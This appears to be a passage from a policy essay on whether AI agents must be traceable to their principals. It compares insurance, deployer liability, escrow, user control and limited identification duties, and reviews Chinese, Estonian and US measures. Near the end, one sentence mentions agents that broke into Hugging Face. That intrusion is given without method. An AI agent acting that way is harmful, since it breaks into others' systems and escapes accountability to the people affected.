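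He and colleagues value the other three approaches and limit their thesis to acts with legal consequences, such as fraud, injury and breach of contract. The thesis therefore can't justify a duty that also covers an agent reading flat listings.

### Objections to the premises

Better prevention would reduce the need for remedies. For example, a payment company that consulted the land register could stop many fraudulent deposits. But even the best monitors miss some violations, and forged documents can get past them, so some harm will remain. How much remains matters, because identification would burden everyone who uses an agent.

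A remedy that depends on the state may also come too late. In the Chinese system, Ana would depend on an authority that might have little interest in €600. For readers who cannot accept this, He and colleagues advise rejecting the model. A registry could reduce the problem by forwarding Ana's claim to the pseudonymous principal and giving a small-claims court the name only if the principal failed to reply within, say, 14 days. That might settle many honest disputes, but a fraudster would ignore the claim, and Ana would still have to wait for the court.

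#### Compensation without a name

Ana might get her money back without anyone identifying the fraudster. If every deposit is €600 and one in 1,000 goes to a fraudster, an insurer would need to collect 60 cents per deposit to refund all the victims. A remedy still requires a definite legal person to provide it, but that can be the insurer instead of the wrongdoer.

A *bond* works in a similar way. Each principal leaves, say, €1,000 with the payment company, which uses the money to pay anyone the agent harms. This would cover Ana's loss, but not the combined losses of ten applicants who had each paid the same agent €600.

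Insurance compensates victims but does little to deter fraud. The fraudster keeps the €600 and can start again the next day. If fraud rose to one deposit in 20, the insurer would need to charge €30 per deposit, and honest tenants would probably pay it. Insurance is a good substitute for identification when losses are small and rare, but not when fraud is organised.

The law could instead make the deployer pay, since Flatfinder is easier to find than its customers. How much this helps depends on the liability rule. According to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, China's Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when the software is more autonomous. Even so, a carefully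 run service might owe Ana nothing if a fraudster used it.

Strict liability, under which the deployer pays whether or not it was at fault, would remove that obstacle. But Flatfinder would then have good reason to demand every customer's passport, so customers would lose their privacy to the company even if no law required identification. Strict liability also wouldn't help against people who run their own agents.

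A third possibility is to make the agents themselves the defendant. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* reports that Argentina is drafting a law to register businesses made up of AI agents as "non-human corporations". Ana could sue such a business, but she would recover only what it owned, and a fraudster could make sure it owned nothing.

These alternatives weaken the fourth premise. Ana needs to be able to reach someone who will pay, such as an insurer or a deployer. Being able to reach the principal matters more when the aim is to punish a fraudster or prevent further fraud.

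#### Identity and intent

Knowing who is behind an agent doesn't reveal what that person intends. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) applies this point to the identity systems that companies are building for the web. These systems can identify a visitor but can't determine whether a site should let the visitor in. A verified principal may be dishonest, or an honest principal's agent may have been hijacked. Tracing an agent may also lead to a straw principal, who stands in for the real one.

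He and colleagues concede that a trace may lead to a specific person who isn't responsible, and that finding the person who is can take further investigation. This answers the objection for remedies, since a court can hear evidence about what happened once it has someone to question. But it also means that an ID gives a landlord little reason to believe an agent is safe to deal with.

#### Agents that ignore the law

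Compulsory registration can work if honest businesses enforce it, even though a fraudster who ignores the law against fraud will probably ignore a law on registration too. If the law barred payment companies from sending deposits to unidentified recipients, the fraudster would have to register, find someone to register in their place, or go without the money.

This depends on the business being able to recognise an agent and refuse it. *Back to the Future*, a paper by two staff members at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that companies may struggle to distinguish a consumer's agent from a human, especially if the consumer has given the agent their own password. An unregistered agent that logged in as Ana would look like Ana. To catch it, the booking platform might have to make every visitor prove that they were human or had a registered agent, so a duty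 meant for agents would also affect people who don't use them.

Voluntary registration can also become compulsory in practice. He et al. expect pressure to join the Chinese identity system to grow as more services ask for proof. If every bank, landlord and shop refused unbound agents, Ana's legal right to use one would do her little good.

### Anonymous speech and new uses of the data

A general duty to make agents identifiable would also cover people who have harmed nobody. Suppose a nurse finds that a hospital falsified its safety records and asks an agent to send the evidence to a newspaper. If the agent carries a traceable ID, the nurse has to trust that no official will misuse it, for example to protect a government-run hospital. Some people in this position would say nothing for fear of being traced, even if nobody ever carried out a trace.

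Supporters of the duty can reply that the nurse could send the documents without an agent. That is true today, but this reply weakens as people use agents for more of their writing. An agent can also help a whistleblower by rewriting a message so that colleagues don't recognise the writer's style.

The US Supreme Court considered a related question about people in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. The majority held that the state could punish fraud directly but could not outlaw a whole category of anonymous speech to prevent it. An American court might treat an agent distributing leaflets differently from a person doing so, but the distinction between punishing fraud and banning anonymity would apply to both.

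The purpose of tracing may expand as well. He and colleagues describe how an authority may at first use tracing only for serious crimes, then extend it to minor infractions, civil disputes and finally routine surveillance. For example, a tax office might ask for the names behind every agent that had arranged a short-term let. Cryptography can't prevent this if the law changes. He and colleagues propose an independent oversight body with real power, regular reviews after which the tracing power lapses unless lawmakers renew it, and published statistics on traces. These would make expansion easier to notice and reverse, but they depend on institutions that a government could weaken.

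Some people would be unable to register. The Chinese system requires a face check, and He and colleagues acknowledge that face recognition fails more often for some demographic groups. While registration is voluntary, a person who fails the check loses access only to services that require registration. Under a general duty to register, that person could not lawfully use an agent at all, unless the law provided another way to register.

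### The case against exceptional access

Security researchers have long opposed *exceptional access*, a built-in way for authorities to get past encryption. Harold Abelson and colleagues set out the case against it in two reports, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997) and *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). The reports are about access to encrypted data, but much of their reasoning also applies to a system that lets authorities uncover a hidden identity. He and colleagues divide the case into three arguments and respond to each.

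The first argument is that exceptional access creates a concentrated target, because anyone who steals the means of access can use it against everybody. He and colleagues think that splitting the link between two agencies solves this. The split is a good defense against a single theft, but a less convincing answer to critics of government access. The US government's Clipper chip, an encryption device from the 1990s, also split each key between two government offices, and the controversy continued. A general duty that let ordinary companies keep names and agent identifiers in one database would not have this protection.

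Complexity is the second argument, since every added mechanism can fail or give attackers a way in. He and colleagues say they have only partly met this objection, by dividing the work between institutions instead of inventing a new cryptographic protocol. But institutions also need software to enrol people, pass on revocations and handle court orders. One broken connection can stop a revocation from taking effect, and a national duty would need a great many connections.

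The third argument is that lawful tracing sets a precedent. Once one country builds a system for it, the practice comes to seem normal and other governments can ask for the same. A democracy that required every agent to be traceable would find it harder to object when an authoritarian government made the same demand of the same companies. He and colleagues admit that their architecture doesn't address this problem at all.

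Exceptional access to identities is less dangerous than exceptional access to encrypted data in one way, because a thief who steals the link between Ana and her agent learns who was behind it but doesn't automatically get its messages. It is more dangerous in another way, because Ana can't replace her name as a company can replace a stolen encryption key, and she can't undo what the thief has learned about her past.

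He and colleagues answer the critics more generally, pointing out that a system nobody can ever trace lets its users escape accountability. They consider some lawful access unavoidable and want to debate how to constrain it. This argument is persuasive for a stolen deposit, because somebody has lost money and may need a court's help. It is much weaker for a viewing request, where limiting the number of requests prevents most of the harm.

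### The proportionality test

Courts in many countries use a *proportionality* test to decide whether a government may limit a right. They consider whether the measure has a proper purpose, whether it can achieve that purpose, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the intrusion.

He and colleagues adapt this test to choose between three arrangements. Under *user control*, Ana holds her own credentials and decides what to disclose, as in the European Union's digital identity wallet. Under *state escrow*, government bodies keep the link between Ana and her agent. Under a *threshold scheme*, several trustees must cooperate before anyone can identify her.

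The choice between escrow and user control depends mainly on whether private firms or the state pose the greater threat to the principal. If private firms do, He and colleagues favour escrow because it keeps names away from those firms, but they favour user control if the state is the greater threat, because escrow would strengthen it. The choice can also change depending on how serious the legal consequences of the agent's actions are and whether courts constrain the state.

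| Greater threat to the principal | Do courts constrain the state? | Result, for acts with legal consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms | Yes | State escrow is defensible |
| Private firms | Nobody can show that they do | Do not use escrow |
| The state | Whatever the answer | User control by default |

The test is useful because it makes people say what they are afraid of. But people in the same country may have different fears. Ana is mainly concerned about the booking platform, so escrow might suit her if her country has independent courts. A journalist in the next flat may be more afraid of the government. One compulsory national system can't suit them both, and it seems wrong to let the majority, who fear companies, choose the system for people who are in danger from the state.

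He and colleagues also run into difficulty when they apply the test to their own system. They accept that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better, so a court looking for the least intrusive measure might reject their split between two agencies unless the government could show that a threshold scheme would not work in practice.

They also decline to say whether China's courts constrain the tracing authority, or whether companies or the state pose the greater threat there. They regard these as legal questions outside their expertise, and present the system only as evidence that such a system is feasible. But their own test rules out escrow unless someone can show that courts constrain the state, so they have not justified using it in China.

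User control has problems too. Ana could refuse to disclose anything, and a court would have no built-in way to find her. She also couldn't personally approve every disclosure by an agent that made thousands of decisions. He et al. add that EU law forbids issuers from tracking without permission how people use their credentials, but the wallet's current design doesn't enforce this. The issuer's signature stays the same each time a person shows the credential, so an issuer that cooperated with a website could recognise it. Replacing those signatures with ones that change at every use would fix this weakness without giving the state more power.

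Finally, He and colleagues predict that differences between courts will divide the market for agents. Suppose Ana's agent, registered in a country with independent courts, deals with a landlord's agent from a country without them. Ana's country should refuse the other country's request for her name unless it passes the same legal process as a domestic request. Businesses may then avoid agents whose principals they can't pursue. Future agreements between countries on recognising each other's agent IDs will help test the prediction.

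### What governments have done

#### China

On May 8, 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a translation. The departments say they will "explore" registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities, help people find agents and let people look up an agent's developer and compliance certificates. They also plan to explore blockchain records that would make agents' behaviour traceable in important applications.

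These passages do not order anyone to register an agent. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (Xinhua, 2026) and *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents* (Yang, 2026) both describe the Opinions as guidelines. In the *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026), an official of the internet regulator says they are meant to carry out the government's "AI+" policy, which promotes AI use across the economy. The Opinions therefore look like instructions about future policy that place no direct legal duty on people like Ana.

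They could still lead to binding rules. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and then apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. Geopolitechs writes that such sectors "will face" these measures. That is a reasonable forecast, but the binding force would have to come from the other laws. For entertainment and office work, the departments prefer self-assessment, reporting and industry rules. A search for a flat would probably count as low-risk, but paying a deposit might fall under financial regulation.

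The Opinions are easy to confuse with separate rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on July 15. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps as that date approached. The companies were preparing for the humanlike-service rules, so their response is not evidence that the Opinions are binding.

China's national standards on identity codes are also voluntary so far. They are meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). The Opinions call for wider use of the national standards on connecting agents, and separately support mandatory standards in sectors such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba,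 Tencent and Xiaomi signed a self-discipline convention led by a research institute under the industry ministry. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists its eight commitments, the first being to build systems for verifying and trusting agents. The convention is self-regulation, so it places no legal duty on other companies or the public.

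#### Estonia

Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal for "AI ID codes" on June 17, 2026. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes them mainly as a way to give agents limited powers. Today, a person may have to give an AI assistant full access to an account. With an ID code, the person could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or drawing up a payment, or could limit how much it spends.

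The announcement contains no law, start date or obligation to register. CPO Magazine reports that the codes would go to agents with high-level permissions, but the government's text covers AI that acts for people, companies and organisations, and has no such condition.

Staff on a related project, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, are working out how the public services that would have to accept these agents can check whom an agent represents and what it may do. The project has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028, and its staff plan to test one complete service. They distinguish between reading information, taking an action and obtaining a signature, so that permission for one doesn't imply permission for the others. If Ana let her agent look up her address in a government register, the agent could not use that permission to change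 the address.

#### The United States

Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August 2026 that agents need a common identity system. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) compares the requirement to a digital birth certificate for people, devices and agents. Intelligence agencies have tried to give every user as little access as possible, which is hard to do with agents because they need broad access to work independently. Cossa's office planned to start testing an identity service in the autumn. The plan concerns the government's own networks and would not affect agents the public uses elsewhere.

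NIST's work is aimed at organisations that run agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents inside companies and government agencies. The project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources for now, so it wouldn't help a landlord decide whether to trust a message from Ana's agent. Later work may consider individual and public-facing agents. The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

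The project should eventually produce a practice guide that companies could choose to follow. NIST staff want every agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. They also recognise that people will keep sharing passwords with their agents unless the secure method is easier. Giving each agent its own identifier makes sense whatever the law requires, because a landlord or bank that can't tell Ana from her agent can't tell which of them approved a payment.

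| Measure | Is it binding? | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| China's Implementation Opinions | They guide policy but impose no direct duty to register | Developers, platforms and service providers; possible filing in sensitive sectors |
| China's industry convention | No | The 20 founding organisations |
| Estonia's AI ID codes | No, only a plan | AI that acts for people, companies and organisations |
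| Estonia's Aruait project | No, research and a pilot | Public services and the agents that use them |
| US intelligence identity service | Only a pilot, for internal use | People, devices and agents on the agencies' systems |
| NIST's project | No | Companies and public agencies that run agents |

None of these measures requires private individuals to register an agent for everyday use. They mostly cover permissions, security and technical standards, which are easier to agree on than a duty to be traceable.

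### A general duty or one limited to risky acts

He and colleagues support lawful tracing by comparing it with banking. Apart from cash, they write, no major country allows anonymous and untraceable large-scale financial dealings. International standards against money laundering have eliminated anonymous bank accounts. But this comparison supports a narrower rule than "every agent must be identifiable", because a bank checks the people who open accounts, not everyone who reads its website or asks about its opening hours.

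A law could copy this approach and require identification only when an agent does something risky:

| What the agent does | General duty | Limited duty |
|---|---|---|
| Reads flat listings | Traceable | No identification |
| Asks for a viewing | Traceable | A limit on requests, without a name |
| Sends documents to a newspaper | Traceable | No identification |
| Opens a bank account | Traceable | Traceable |
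| Collects a holding deposit | Traceable | Traceable |

The limited duty is easier to enforce because a bank or payment company is already involved in the risky act and can refuse to carry it out. A general duty would need someone to check agents that only read or send messages, and often nobody can. Ana would also lose little privacy under the limited duty, because her bank already knows her name.

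A limited duty can also avoid the question of what counts as an agent. With a general duty, lawmakers would have to decide whether it covers a simple program that alerts Ana to new flats, or a writing assistant that sends a message only after she approves it. A limited duty, such as requiring payment companies to identify anyone who collects deposits, could apply equally to a person, a simple program and an AI agent.

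The duty to be identifiable could fall on the party that receives the money. The payment company would have to know who was collecting Ana's €600, while Ana could remain pseudonymous to the platform and the landlord until they needed her name for a lease. This would identify the people best placed to commit deposit fraud. But if applicants' agents sent forged payslips, landlords would need similar protection, perhaps a traceable pseudonym for anyone who submits proof of income.

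Fraudsters would look for gaps in any list of risky acts. If payments under €500 were exempt, a fraudster could ask for two deposits of €300, so the payment company would have to add up payments to the same recipient. A fraudster might also send thousands of messages persuading people to pay through another service. The list would not cover those messages. The receiving account would still lead to a name, but that name might belong to a straw principal.

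Some harmful acts involve no payment or bank account. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not ask for permission, so a law requiring them to show an ID would not have stopped them. A more useful rule for such cases would require large deployers to keep records that let them recognise their own agents' actions, and to search those records promptly when a victim reported an attack. Under that rule, Hugging Face might not have had to wait until OpenAI happened to find matching credentials. The rule would cover a small number of large companies, and Ana would not have to register anything. An attacker running an open model on their own computer would escape it, but they would probably escape a general duty too.
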